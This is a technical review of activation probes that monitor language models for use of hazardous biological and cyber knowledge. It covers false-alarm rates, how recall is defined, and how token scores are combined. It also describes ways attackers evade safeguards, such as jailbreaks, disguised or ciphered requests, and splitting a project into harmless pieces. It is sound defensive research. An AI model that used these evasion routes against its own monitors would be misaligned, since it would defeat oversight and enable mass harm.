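# Monitoring language models' internal use of hazardous knowledge: base rates, false alarms and adaptive attackers

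## Background: deployment safeguards, activations and the four outcomes of an alarm

An activation monitor is a safeguard that the provider of a large language model runs while people use the model. It feeds some of the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, to a small classifier called a probe, and raises an alarm when the probe's score passes a set limit. Providers want these monitors to catch attempts to obtain hazardous knowledge, which is information in the model that would materially help someone cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Almost all requests are harmless, so a monitor has far more chances to raise a false alarm than a true one.

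### Why providers add monitors to refusal training

Current models can give dangerous help, most clearly in cybersecurity. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore rated the model "Critical", the top level of its risk framework.

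The evidence on biology is more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, gives Astra the lower rating of "High", which stands for meaningful help to novices who want to create known severe threats. Astra scored 55.8% on a test of 322 questions about virology experiments, in which an answer earned credit only if it picked out every true statement and no false one. On the same test, 36 expert virologists had averaged 22.1%. Astra scored 41% on open questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, below the 54% that marks a strong human expert. Answering questions also differs from working in a laboratory, and OpenAI describes the High rating as a precaution. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states more directly that the company's own model, Claude Fable 5, could give a malicious actor "significant uplift".

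The first defence is to train the model to refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway, and some reasons why jailbreaks work are known. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, note that trained refusal can depend on the first few words of the reply rather than on the model recognising harm. Persuasive framing makes a refusal less likely, while alarming but harmless wording makes one more likely.

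Training alone used to leave a large gap. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons on a Claude model. With only its training for protection, the model refused 14% of them. With added classifiers that screened prompts and answers, the system refused over 95%. Training has improved a great deal since then. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests without added safeguards, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still gets through, and an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, which real ones are not quite, eight would give a better than even chance of at least one success.

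Outside testers find the same unevenness in complete systems with all safeguards switched on. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute has tested. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, attacked four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Two withstood the attacks, but the other two were vulnerable to reusable jailbreaks that cost under $300 to find.

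So providers treat refusal as one layer among several. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say they turned to monitoring because refusal training is weak, and their work informed the probes Google DeepMind now runs on Gemini. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes newly added activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI uses them alongside trained refusals, scans of the output and a search for suspicious patterns across conversations.

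### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and turns each token into a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. The lists then go through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer updates every token's list with information from the tokens before it, so after a few layers the list for "culture" differs between a question about opera and a question about bacteria. The numbers in these lists are called activations. Every token the model reads or writes has one list at each layer, and the model uses the latest token's list at the last layer to choose the next token.

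Developers train a probe on examples because people cannot interpret a model's activations just by looking at the numbers. They collect exchanges (each a user's prompt with its conversational context and the model's reply), label each one hazardous or harmless, run them through the model, record the activations and fit a classifier to predict the labels from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score.

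The older kind of monitor reads the words instead. Sharma and colleagues used two additional language models, one to check the prompt and one to check the answer as it appeared. This worked, but it added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, and Kramár and colleagues note that a text monitor as capable as the monitored model could double it. A probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations it reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe reading 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate language model, with four billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many.

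How well probes perform is less settled. In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reported that linear probes performed on par with a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Kramár and colleagues used more elaborate probes and came close to the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, used as a classifier.

Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives a short proof that a good enough reader of the input text could work out anything a probe can, because a fixed model's activations are determined entirely by that text. A probe's advantage is that the model has already done the work of processing the text. Experiments differ on whether this makes a probe better than a text classifier that needs little computation. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their text classifiers tended to err on different exchanges, so combining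 a probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. Mishra and colleagues tested 15 open models on reworded prompts and found that probes that read the activations at the end of the user's request did only about as well as simple text classifiers trained on the same examples. The case for reading activations therefore rests more firmly on saving computation than on special insight.

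### The four outcomes

A monitor either raises an alarm on an exchange or does not, and the exchange is either hazardous or not, so there are four possible outcomes. The table sorts 1,000 invented exchanges, 100 of them hazardous, into these outcomes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false positives, or false alarms) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
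| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Five rates follow from it:

- The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are hazardous: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of hazardous exchanges that the monitor flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are hazardous: 90 of 135, or 67%.
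- The flag rate is the share of all exchanges that it flags, rightly or wrongly: 135 of 1,000, or 13.5%.

Most confusion about monitors comes from mixing up the denominators. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that trigger an alarm. In the table this rate is 5%, but a third of the alarms are false because there are nine times as many harmless exchanges as hazardous ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, therefore depends on the base rate, which is far lower in real traffic than the 10% chosen here.

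The rates also differ in how easily a provider can learn them. To learn the flag rate, the provider only has to count flagged exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. A probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a text classifier for a second check, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Even if all of those refusals had been mistakes, the system's false positive rate could hardly have exceeded 0.05%. To learn the precision, someone has to review the flagged exchanges and decide which were hazardous. The detection rate is the hardest to learn because it requires knowing about the hazardous exchanges that the monitor missed. Developers mostly estimate it from test attacks they create themselves.

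A monitor's false positive rate depends on the harmless traffic it is tested on, so a reported rate means little without a description of that traffic. Some harmless requests, which researchers call hard negatives, closely resemble hazardous ones. For example, a scientist making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts, but 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions that looked like attacks.

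### Thresholds, ROC curves and AUROC

A probe produces a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. An activation monitor is a probe with a threshold, running on live traffic, together with a rule for what happens when it fires. If the provider raised the threshold used in the table, the same probe might flag only 60 of the 100 hazardous exchanges but just 9 of the 900 harmless ones, for a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%. With a lower threshold, it might flag 97 of the hazardous exchanges and 180 of the harmless ones, for rates of 97% and 20%. Unless the scores of the two groups do not overlap at all, the provider has to trade missed hazardous exchanges against false alarms. The scores usually overlap when the harmless requests deal with the same material as the hazardous ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examines this situation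 with closely matched pairs of requests.

A receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, shows all these settings at once. It plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, so the three settings above are three points on one curve. Researchers often boil the curve down to the area under it, the AUROC. This area equals the probability that a random hazardous example scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

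AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ · P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the hazardous example's score and S⁻ is the harmless example's score. A probe that scores examples at random gets 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

AUROC is useful for comparing probes before anyone has picked a threshold. It is a poor guide to a monitor that may flag only one harmless exchange in a thousand, because false positive rates that low cover a thousandth of the plot's width and can add at most 0.001 to the area. Suppose Probe A scores every hazardous example above 99% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 1%, which gives it an AUROC of 0.99. Probe B scores 90% of the hazardous examples above all the harmless ones and scores the other 10% no differently from harmless ones, so its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Probe B catches 90% of the hazardous examples, while Probe A catches none because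 its top-scoring 1% of harmless examples use up all the permitted false alarms.

Gao found a milder version of this in real data, with a probe that predicted whether a small model would refuse a request. Retraining the probe to do well at false positive rates below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% when the threshold was set for a 10% false positive limit, and it raised fewer false alarms. The finding is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt at a 5% limit made detection worse. It still shows that AUROC and the detection rate at a given limit can move in opposite directions.

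Test size is a further obstacle. A developer might set the threshold at the highest score among the harmless test examples, so that none of them triggers an alarm, and hope that the true false positive rate is tiny. Gao gives the number of independent harmless examples, m, that this takes. To be 95% sure that the true rate is at most α,

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

A limit of 5% requires 59 examples, a limit of 0.1% about 3,000, and a limit of 0.01% about 30,000. A test with a few hundred harmless prompts can yield a respectable AUROC and still be too small to show whether the false-alarm rate is low enough for deployment.

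Engineers who run physical alarms already report detection rates at a fixed false positive rate, as *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) does for attacks on industrial plants. The plant detector checks for attacks every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. Operators can expect about three false alarms a day at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 29 at 1%. A provider that screens a million harmless exchanges a day would get 1,000 false alarms at the first rate and 10,000 at the second. Whether an activation monitor is worth running at either rate depends on what each alarm triggers and on how many of the rare hazardous exchanges the monitor catches.

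## What counts as retrieving hazardous knowledge

Nobody can count a monitor's hits and false alarms before deciding what a hit is. With activation monitors the decision is harder than it looks, because "dangerous use of what the model knows" can mean at least five things:

- A dangerous topic. The exchange is about a subject such as virology or malware, whatever the user wants with it.
- A harmful request. The user asks for help that would make serious harm easier if the model gave it.
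- Recall of a hazardous fact. While computing its reply, the model brings hazardous knowledge out of its parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training.
- A harmful output. The reply contains the hazardous information or carries out the harmful act.
- The user's intent. The person at the keyboard means to do harm.

A history lesson about a wartime weapons programme has a dangerous topic but often nothing else on the list. Gao draws similar distinctions, sorting monitor targets into properties of the input, future behaviour, properties of the finished output, and causal states. Gao adds that renaming a target does not turn evidence about it into evidence about a different target. Gao does not include the user's intent as a target.

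Most published monitors target the topic, the request or the output. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to spot conversations whose text suggests that significant harm could follow. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) targets harmful prompts. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used 2,610 passages that experts labelled by hand for restricted content such as harassment and violence. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads activations token by token while the model writes, so it can catch a harmful dialogue before the reply is complete.

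Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, reports that a linear probe can detect "harmful intent" in 12 fairly small models. But *The Entanglement Wall* describes the method as comparing harmful instructions from one public collection with ordinary instructions from another. These examples carry no information about who wrote them or why, so the probe learns to detect harmful requests rather than the intent behind them.

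### How a model recalls a fact

Looking inside the model is attractive because it offers a way to detect recall. Interpretability researchers have studied recall closely, but nearly always with harmless facts. Much of the groundwork dates from 2022 and 2023, when Meng and colleagues and then *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) traced single facts through a model's layers.

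*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the resulting account of how models retrieve facts, using the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a model should complete with "German". Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms one token's activations at a time. In this account, early attention layers gather the pieces of the name onto its last token. Feed-forward parts, mostly early ones, then add facts about the person to that token's activations, including facts the prompt doesn't ask for. Information about the relation, here "mother tongue", moves to the last token of the prompt, where attention picks out the fact that fits.

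In 2023 Hase and colleagues showed that the best place to edit a fact is often not the place where tracing finds it. Hochman and colleagues offer an explanation. They made two eight-billion-parameter models skip layers. For example, they fed the activations for "Angela Merkel" from one layer straight into a later one, and filled the layers in between with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it had not needed the skipped layers. Most facts required several layers with gaps between them, and were usually complete by the early-to-middle layers. Most also had at least one backup route through deeper layers, so a probe on a single layer could miss a fact retrieved by another route.

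Where recall happens in the network also varies between model families. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early attention layers in Qwen models contribute more than the feed-forward layers to recall at the end of the subject's name. Developers would probably have to redesign a recall probe for each new model.

Since 2025, researchers have traced circuits, sets of components that together produce a behaviour. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) draws on this work to distinguish two functions of the feed-forward layers. They combine features already present, and they retrieve facts that go with the combination. The paper's account is deliberately idealised. Real models represent far more features than they have neurons, so each feature is spread over many neurons and is hard to isolate.

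A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that each will match a recognisable concept. Tillman and Mossing trained one on activations from GPT-4o, with about 512,000 features and 64 active per token. Probes that used the roughly 1,000 features most relevant to a category did better than probes on the raw activations, although other teams have found little or no benefit. An autoencoder may also miss the hazardous knowledge a monitor is looking for, since nothing guarantees that it will find the particular concept a safety rule needs, as Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAVEL*.

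The closest work to a recall probe is Popovič and Färber's (2026) *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, which studies ordinary facts. They gave models sentences with two names blanked out, asked for the completed text, and recorded each attention head's contribution just before the model wrote the second name. A linear probe trained on five examples per relation then identified which of five relations, such as parent and child, linked the names. It was right about 90% of the time, against 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that a model's activations reveal the kind of fact it is recalling. But the relation could usually be inferred from the sentence's wording too, and dedicated text methods exceed 97% on a harder version of the task. The probe also only distinguishes kinds of fact, while a hazard monitor would have to tell a dangerous fact from a harmless one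 of the same kind.

None of the published monitors described above or in Mishra and colleagues' survey of related work targets the recall of hazardous facts. Most learn from labelled requests, passages or dialogues. Rozenfeld and colleagues instead trained theirs on concepts. They wrote short sentences that express a concept such as making a threat, told the model to think about that concept while revising each sentence, and recorded the activations of the tokens it generated. Their monitor combines detectors trained on these activations into rules. A phishing rule, for instance, fires when the model is creating content that tells someone to click a link, grant access or hand over personal information. These concepts describe what the model is doing with a text, and none corresponds to a stored fact.

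### Training that confines hazardous knowledge

Detecting when a model recalls hazardous knowledge would be easier if developers knew where in the model that knowledge was stored. Several recent training methods try to confine it to a known part of the model, so far in order to remove it or restrict access to it.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve some attention heads and feed-forward units for one domain. When the model trains on text labelled as part of that domain, they update only the reserved part. When it trains on text known to lie outside the domain, they switch the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Deleting the reserved part afterwards should delete the knowledge. They tried this on a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology standing in for hazardous knowledge. In a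 smaller test with two languages, knowledge from unlabelled text in the reserved domain still ended up mostly in the reserved part. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the approach to several dual-use capabilities, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. Each capability gets its own module, so a provider could offer different users different versions of one trained model.

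In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) modified mixture-of-experts models that had already been trained. Each layer of these models has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The team added eight experts to every layer and trained the model further so that hazardous text updated only the new experts. Removing the new experts from a Qwen3.5 model lowered its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge from 80.8% to 32.4%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on a broad general-knowledge exam dropped by only 2.9 points.

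A provider could in principle leave such experts in and raise an alarm whenever the router relies on them. None of these papers builds such a monitor, but Jin and colleagues' measurements hint at how one would behave. The new experts received 65–76% of the routing weight on text from the hazardous-biology collection and at most about 20% on general text. For cybersecurity, their share on hazardous text was 35–47%.

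I would be wary of calling that a recall signal.

Jin and colleagues measured the routing while the model processed existing text, so their figures describe reading about hazardous biology, not recalling it from memory. The models also lost some ordinary biology in the procedure. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the general-knowledge exam but accounted for 57–75% of the decline in its score, which suggests that an alarm on the new experts would behave much like a topic detector. Such an alarm would also miss hazardous knowledge stored outside the new experts. In another model, Intern-S2, removing the new experts alone left the hazardous-biology score at 64.3%, and only a further round of unlearning brought it down to 29.6%.

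### Four hard cases

The table shows what an error-free detector of each target would do in four situations that are difficult for any definition to handle. The vaccine case takes up two rows.

| Case | Topic | Request | Recall | Output | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vaccine researcher asks for a hazardous fact | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| An attacker sends the same words | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
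| The model recalls the fact, then refuses | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | Depends on the user |
| The user supplies the dangerous text | Alarm | Depends on the task | Perhaps none | Depends on the reply | Depends on the user |
| A project split into harmless pieces | Perhaps none | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

The researcher and the attacker differ only in the last column. Legitimate work of this kind is common. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. *The Entanglement Wall* treats the correct label as depending on the request's text, the user's intent, and the context, such as the user's role and authorisation. The model receives only the text, in which both legitimate users and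 impostors can claim a role or authorisation.

Whether flagging the researcher is a false alarm therefore depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. Suppose 100 people retrieve the same hazardous fact, one of them is an attacker, and a monitor flags them all. Its precision is 100% if it is meant to detect retrieval of the fact and 1% if it is meant to detect malicious intent. Anthropic defines its biology classifier's target by content and wants it to flag dual-use research as well as plainly harmful requests. By that definition, the classifier is correct to flag a virologist's dual-use question, and Anthropic offers such users a separate access route.

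*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) found that information a model refuses to give can often still be read from its activations, even on innocuous prompts, although the study covered social attributes, not weapons. This fits the finding that a model loads facts nobody asked for when a name appears in the prompt. A detector that fires whenever a hazardous fact is present in the activations might fire when a prompt only mentions a pathogen. To be useful, "recall" has to mean that the fact affects the reply, or would if the model did not refuse.

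A probe can also pick up the refusal itself. Mishra and colleagues distinguish a judgement of the request from the model's plan to refuse it, and test for the plan by looking at prompts on which two models disagree. For models A and B, let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's probe score predicts A's own refusals on those prompts. They compute

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Π would be 0 if both probes responded only to the prompt, and in the same way, because one could then do well only to the extent that the other did badly. A positive value means that each probe follows its own model's decision. For Latent Guard, a published probe method, Π was 0.04 at the end of the user's request and 0.23 just before the reply began. The model's own probability of opening with a refusal, used as a yardstick for a pure plan to refuse, gave 0.45. In one example, a user asked for a three-step plan to "assassinate procrastination".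 Qwen3-8B declined, then offered a plan anyway, and only the later reading raised an alarm. A monitor that depends on the plan to refuse is of little use on requests that a model readily answers, which are the ones the provider most needs to catch.

Recall is too narrow a target because users may supply the dangerous text themselves. Translating a pasted document requires no hazardous knowledge from the model, while correcting it may require a good deal, and both can help an attacker. Rozenfeld and colleagues trained their detectors on activations recorded while the model revised text it had been given. That training does not distinguish between knowledge stored in the model and knowledge supplied in the prompt, which is arguably an advantage for a safeguard.

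A user can split a hazardous project into ordinary questions and assemble the answers elsewhere. Such a project cannot be detected from any single exchange, whichever target the monitor uses. Gao suggests that operators choose a whole task as the unit of an alarm, but this changes what the monitor counts, not what a probe measures in any one exchange.

The most workable definition for single exchanges counts an exchange as hazardous if the model supplies, completes or corrects hazardous information, or would have done so without its safeguards. This applies regardless of who is asking or where the raw material came from. Whether the user has malicious intent is a separate question.

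### The argument that the model "knows"

Rozenfeld and colleagues put the case for looking inside the model in terms of disguise. An attacker can paraphrase a request until a text filter passes it, but an activation monitor detects when the model "internally processes restricted concepts", whatever the wording. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. To help with a disguised request, the model has to recall the hazardous facts that the request calls for.
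2. Recalling them leaves a pattern in the activations that stays much the same when the wording changes.
3. A probe trained on labelled examples learns this pattern.
4. Recalling hazardous facts is a sign of misuse.
5. Therefore a probe can detect misuse that the text conceals.

Research on recall supports the claim that the model must retrieve what it supplies, unless the user has provided the text. However, this evidence comes from simple facts. Hochman and colleagues tested only one-word answers, and recalling a long procedure or a working exploit may not leave comparable traces.

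Evidence that the pattern survives disguise is mixed. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) argues that concealed intent emerges gradually as deeper layers process a prompt's meaning. In a sample of 500 prompts, the average score along a "harm" direction rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32 for harmful prompts and stayed near zero for harmless ones. But averages over a mixed sample do not show that cleverly disguised prompts behave this way. Ball and colleagues, cited by Mishra and colleagues, found that effective jailbreaks suppress the model's representation of harmfulness. If that holds generally, the pattern weakens in the very cases where a provider would want to rely on it.

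The claim about training is even weaker, because nobody has examples labelled for recall. A probe learns whatever separates the examples it gets, which may be topic, phrasing or whether the model is going to refuse. Llorente-Saguer summarised the same layer's activations in two ways and obtained harm directions 73° apart, where 90° would mean no relation. Removing one of them barely affected detection. Both results are evidence against a single internal marker of harm. *The Entanglement Wall* also found that probes with near-perfect scores on broad test sets wrongly flagged most harmless requests that closely matched harmful ones.

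In the vaccine case, we cannot infer misuse from recall, because the researcher and the attacker cause the model to recall the same fact. At most, the argument supports the claim that monitors can detect hazardous knowledge despite disguised wording, not that they can tell a researcher from an attacker.

### The information ceiling

Gao's proof that activations add nothing to the full text makes this limit precise. Let O be everything observable when the monitor makes its decision: the provider's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or search results, and the part of the reply already written. Let A be the activations, and let Y be whatever the monitor should predict, for example whether the user means harm. Since O fixes A, we can write A = f(O), and

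I(Y; A | O) = H(Y | O) − H(Y | O, A) = 0

Here H measures uncertainty, and I is how much learning A reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already has O. Any alarm rule h(A) is also a rule about the text, h(f(O)), so the best possible text-based rule is at least as accurate as the best possible activation-based rule.

Reading a model's activations cannot reveal more about a user's intent than a full analysis of the conversation's text. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the people who would send a particular conversation is an attacker. After someone has taken full account of the text, the probability that this user is an attacker is 0.1%, and reading the activations does not change it. Text classifiers have the same limit. Only information from outside the conversation, such as the account's history or an identity check, can raise the probability.

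The result depends on O being complete. If a text classifier sees only the latest message while the model has the whole conversation, the activations carry information the classifier lacks. Gao asks anyone who claims an advantage for activations to state what was omitted from the classifier's input.

Probes may still have a practical advantage over text classifiers, as Gao accepts, because the ceiling assumes readers with unlimited ability, while real text classifiers are small and learn from limited data. For example, a small classifier may be unable to interpret a request written in a cipher, even though the text contains all the information in principle. If a large model can decode the cipher, its activations may represent the decoded request in a form that a simple probe can use. Tillman and Mossing's statement that activations encode "additional information" makes most sense as a claim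 about what a limited reader can extract.

One experiment shows the difference between having information and being able to use it. Researchers added a question to each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and probed the activations that followed. The question added no information about the passage, yet the probes became more accurate, especially when training examples were scarce, because the extra computation had made the answer easier to read from the activations. The researchers also found that asking the model for a yes or no was a reasonable alternative when computing power was plentiful, and that probes could perform substantially better given enough labelled data.

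Comparisons with text classifiers give the reply limited support. Mishra and colleagues found one clear advantage for activations read at the end of the request. On harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, a linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a text classifier trained on the same examples, but this required 2,000 examples of each class. In Gao's tests, adding activations to a simple word-based classifier greatly improved the detection of high-stakes requests, but on hijacked AI agents, adding activations brought no gain over a stronger text baseline. Gao calls this kind of advantage "restricted predictive value", meaning that it holds against a particular text classifier with particular resources and is not evidence of access to hidden intent.

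## How a probe turns activations into an alarm

A probe fitted to labelled exchanges gives each token a score. The developer must then choose a rule for combining the token scores into one score, and use harmless traffic to set the threshold for an alarm. Two monitors that read the same activations can behave very differently just because they combine the token scores differently.

### Training the classifier

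Confirmed cases of misuse are scarce, so developers mostly use language models to write the training examples. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done for a chemical-weapons probe. The researchers had a model break a written safety policy into single rules. They paired each rule with an invented persona and a situation, such as a role play or an appeal to authority, and generated one harmful and one harmless question for each combination. Because the harmful and harmless questions cover similar material, the probe cannot easily tell them apart by topic alone.

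McKenzie and colleagues found that GPT-4o's first attempts at writing high-stakes requests relied on a few telltale words. They had GPT-4o invent varied situations before writing the requests, then removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by such words. Some clues remained, and phrases like "minor wound" could still mislead the probe when the situation was serious.

Developers also choose which activations to read. McKenzie and colleagues tested the layers of Llama 3.3 70B and chose layer 31 of 80, while Tillman and Mossing got the best results about three quarters of the way through GPT-4o. Cunningham and colleagues used a probe that reads every layer at once. With its threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks in a fixed collection, and it missed more when it read fewer layers.

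Most probes read the residual stream, the running total that each layer updates. A study by He and colleagues also tested probes that read what the attention and feed-forward parts add to that total. In chemistry tests on three models, probes on the feed-forward outputs scored 6.6 to 12 points higher than probes on the residual stream in log-space AUROC, a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false positive rates.

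The classifier itself is usually a logistic regression. For token t with activations x_t, it computes

z_t = w · x_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here w holds one learned weight for each number in x_t, and b is a learned constant. The second line squeezes the score z_t into a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −3 becomes 0.05. Training adjusts w and b to make the following loss as small as possible, where y is 1 for a hazardous example and 0 for a harmless one:

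loss(y, p) = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

Training penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a harmless example adds 4.6 to the loss if its p is 0.99 but only 0.01 if its p is 0.01. Developers usually add a penalty for large weights, because thousands of weights can otherwise fit chance patterns in a small set of examples. The resulting p is not the probability that a live exchange is hazardous, because hazardous examples make up a far larger share of training sets than of real traffic.

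A complication is that the label belongs to the whole exchange, while the probe scores tokens. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns hazardous. If every token inherits its exchange's label, training pushes the probe towards 0.5 on the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the scores over the latest 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score z̄_t, and then weighting each position's loss by

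ω_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

They set τ to 1, so a position that scores 4 counts about 1,100 times as much as one that scores −3. Rating the harmless opening of a hazardous exchange as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, but one confident false alarm accounts for most of the loss on a harmless exchange. This suits a monitor that cuts off a reply at the first alarm. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

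### Combining the token scores

Two invented documents have 1,000 tokens each, and their ordinary tokens score −3 each. Document A is harmless except for a 20-token hazardous passage, whose tokens score 4 each. Document B is entirely harmless, but one token, perhaps the name of a toxin in a crossword, scores 6. The monitor raises an alarm when the combined score is above 0.

| Rule | Combined score | Document A | Document B |
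|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all token scores | −2.86 | −2.99 |
| Maximum | Highest token score | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Rolling mean | Highest average of any 16 consecutive tokens | 4.00 | −2.44 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | Highest value of a running average | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| Moving average, α = 0.1 | Highest value of a running average | 3.15 | −2.10 |
| Attention-weighted | Average in which suspicious tokens count 20 times | −0.97 | −2.82 |

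Averaging dilutes the hazardous passage's scores. The hazardous document, A, still has a higher mean than the harmless document, B, but only by 0.13, and harmless documents can easily differ from one another by more than that. B has the higher maximum, so any threshold on the maximum that catches A also flags B.

A rolling mean separates the two because one spike raises the mean of 16 tokens only slightly. It works best when the window is no longer than the hazardous passage. With a 40-token window, document A would score only 0.5. Kramár and colleagues use 10-token windows, Cunningham and colleagues and *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) use 16, and McKenzie and colleagues use 40.

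The moving average updates itself at each token:

m_t = α · z_t + (1 − α) · m_(t−1)

In the example, the exponential moving average starts at −3. The spike in document B triggers a false alarm with α at 0.5, where the newest token supplies half the average, but not with α at 0.1, the setting He and colleagues chose. Cunningham and colleagues train with a rolling mean but switch to an exponential moving average on live traffic, which requires storing only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

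An attention-weighted probe learns two lists of weights, q and v. The first decides how much a token counts, and the second how hazardous it looks:

score = Σ_t a_t · (v · x_t) / Σ_t a_t, with a_t = exp(q · x_t)

In the example, a_t is 20 for the hazardous passage and for the spike, and 1 for everything else. These weights don't trigger the alarm for document A, because its 980 ordinary tokens together outweigh the passage. If the same passage were in a 100-token document, the document would score 2.83 and trigger the alarm. A softmax probe has no separate q and instead uses each token's own score to set its weight, exp(z_t / φ). At φ = 1 it behaves much like taking the maximum token score, giving document A 3.70 and document B 5.01. At φ = 5, the value McKenzie and colleagues used, it stays close to the mean.

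Kramár and colleagues ran into these problems on real prompts. They trained probes on short cybersecurity requests and tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of harmless code.

| Rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of several maxima, five variants | 0–1.7% | 1.9–82.1% |
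| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Length explains much of the pattern. The mean and the attention-weighted average dilute a short attack in a long text, while each additional harmless token gives the maximum another chance to raise a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent chance q of scoring above the threshold, a harmless text of n tokens would raise a false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q were one in a million, that probability would be 0.1% at 1,000 tokens and 59% at 900,000. Real token scores are not independent, but the risk still grows with length. An attention-weighted probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

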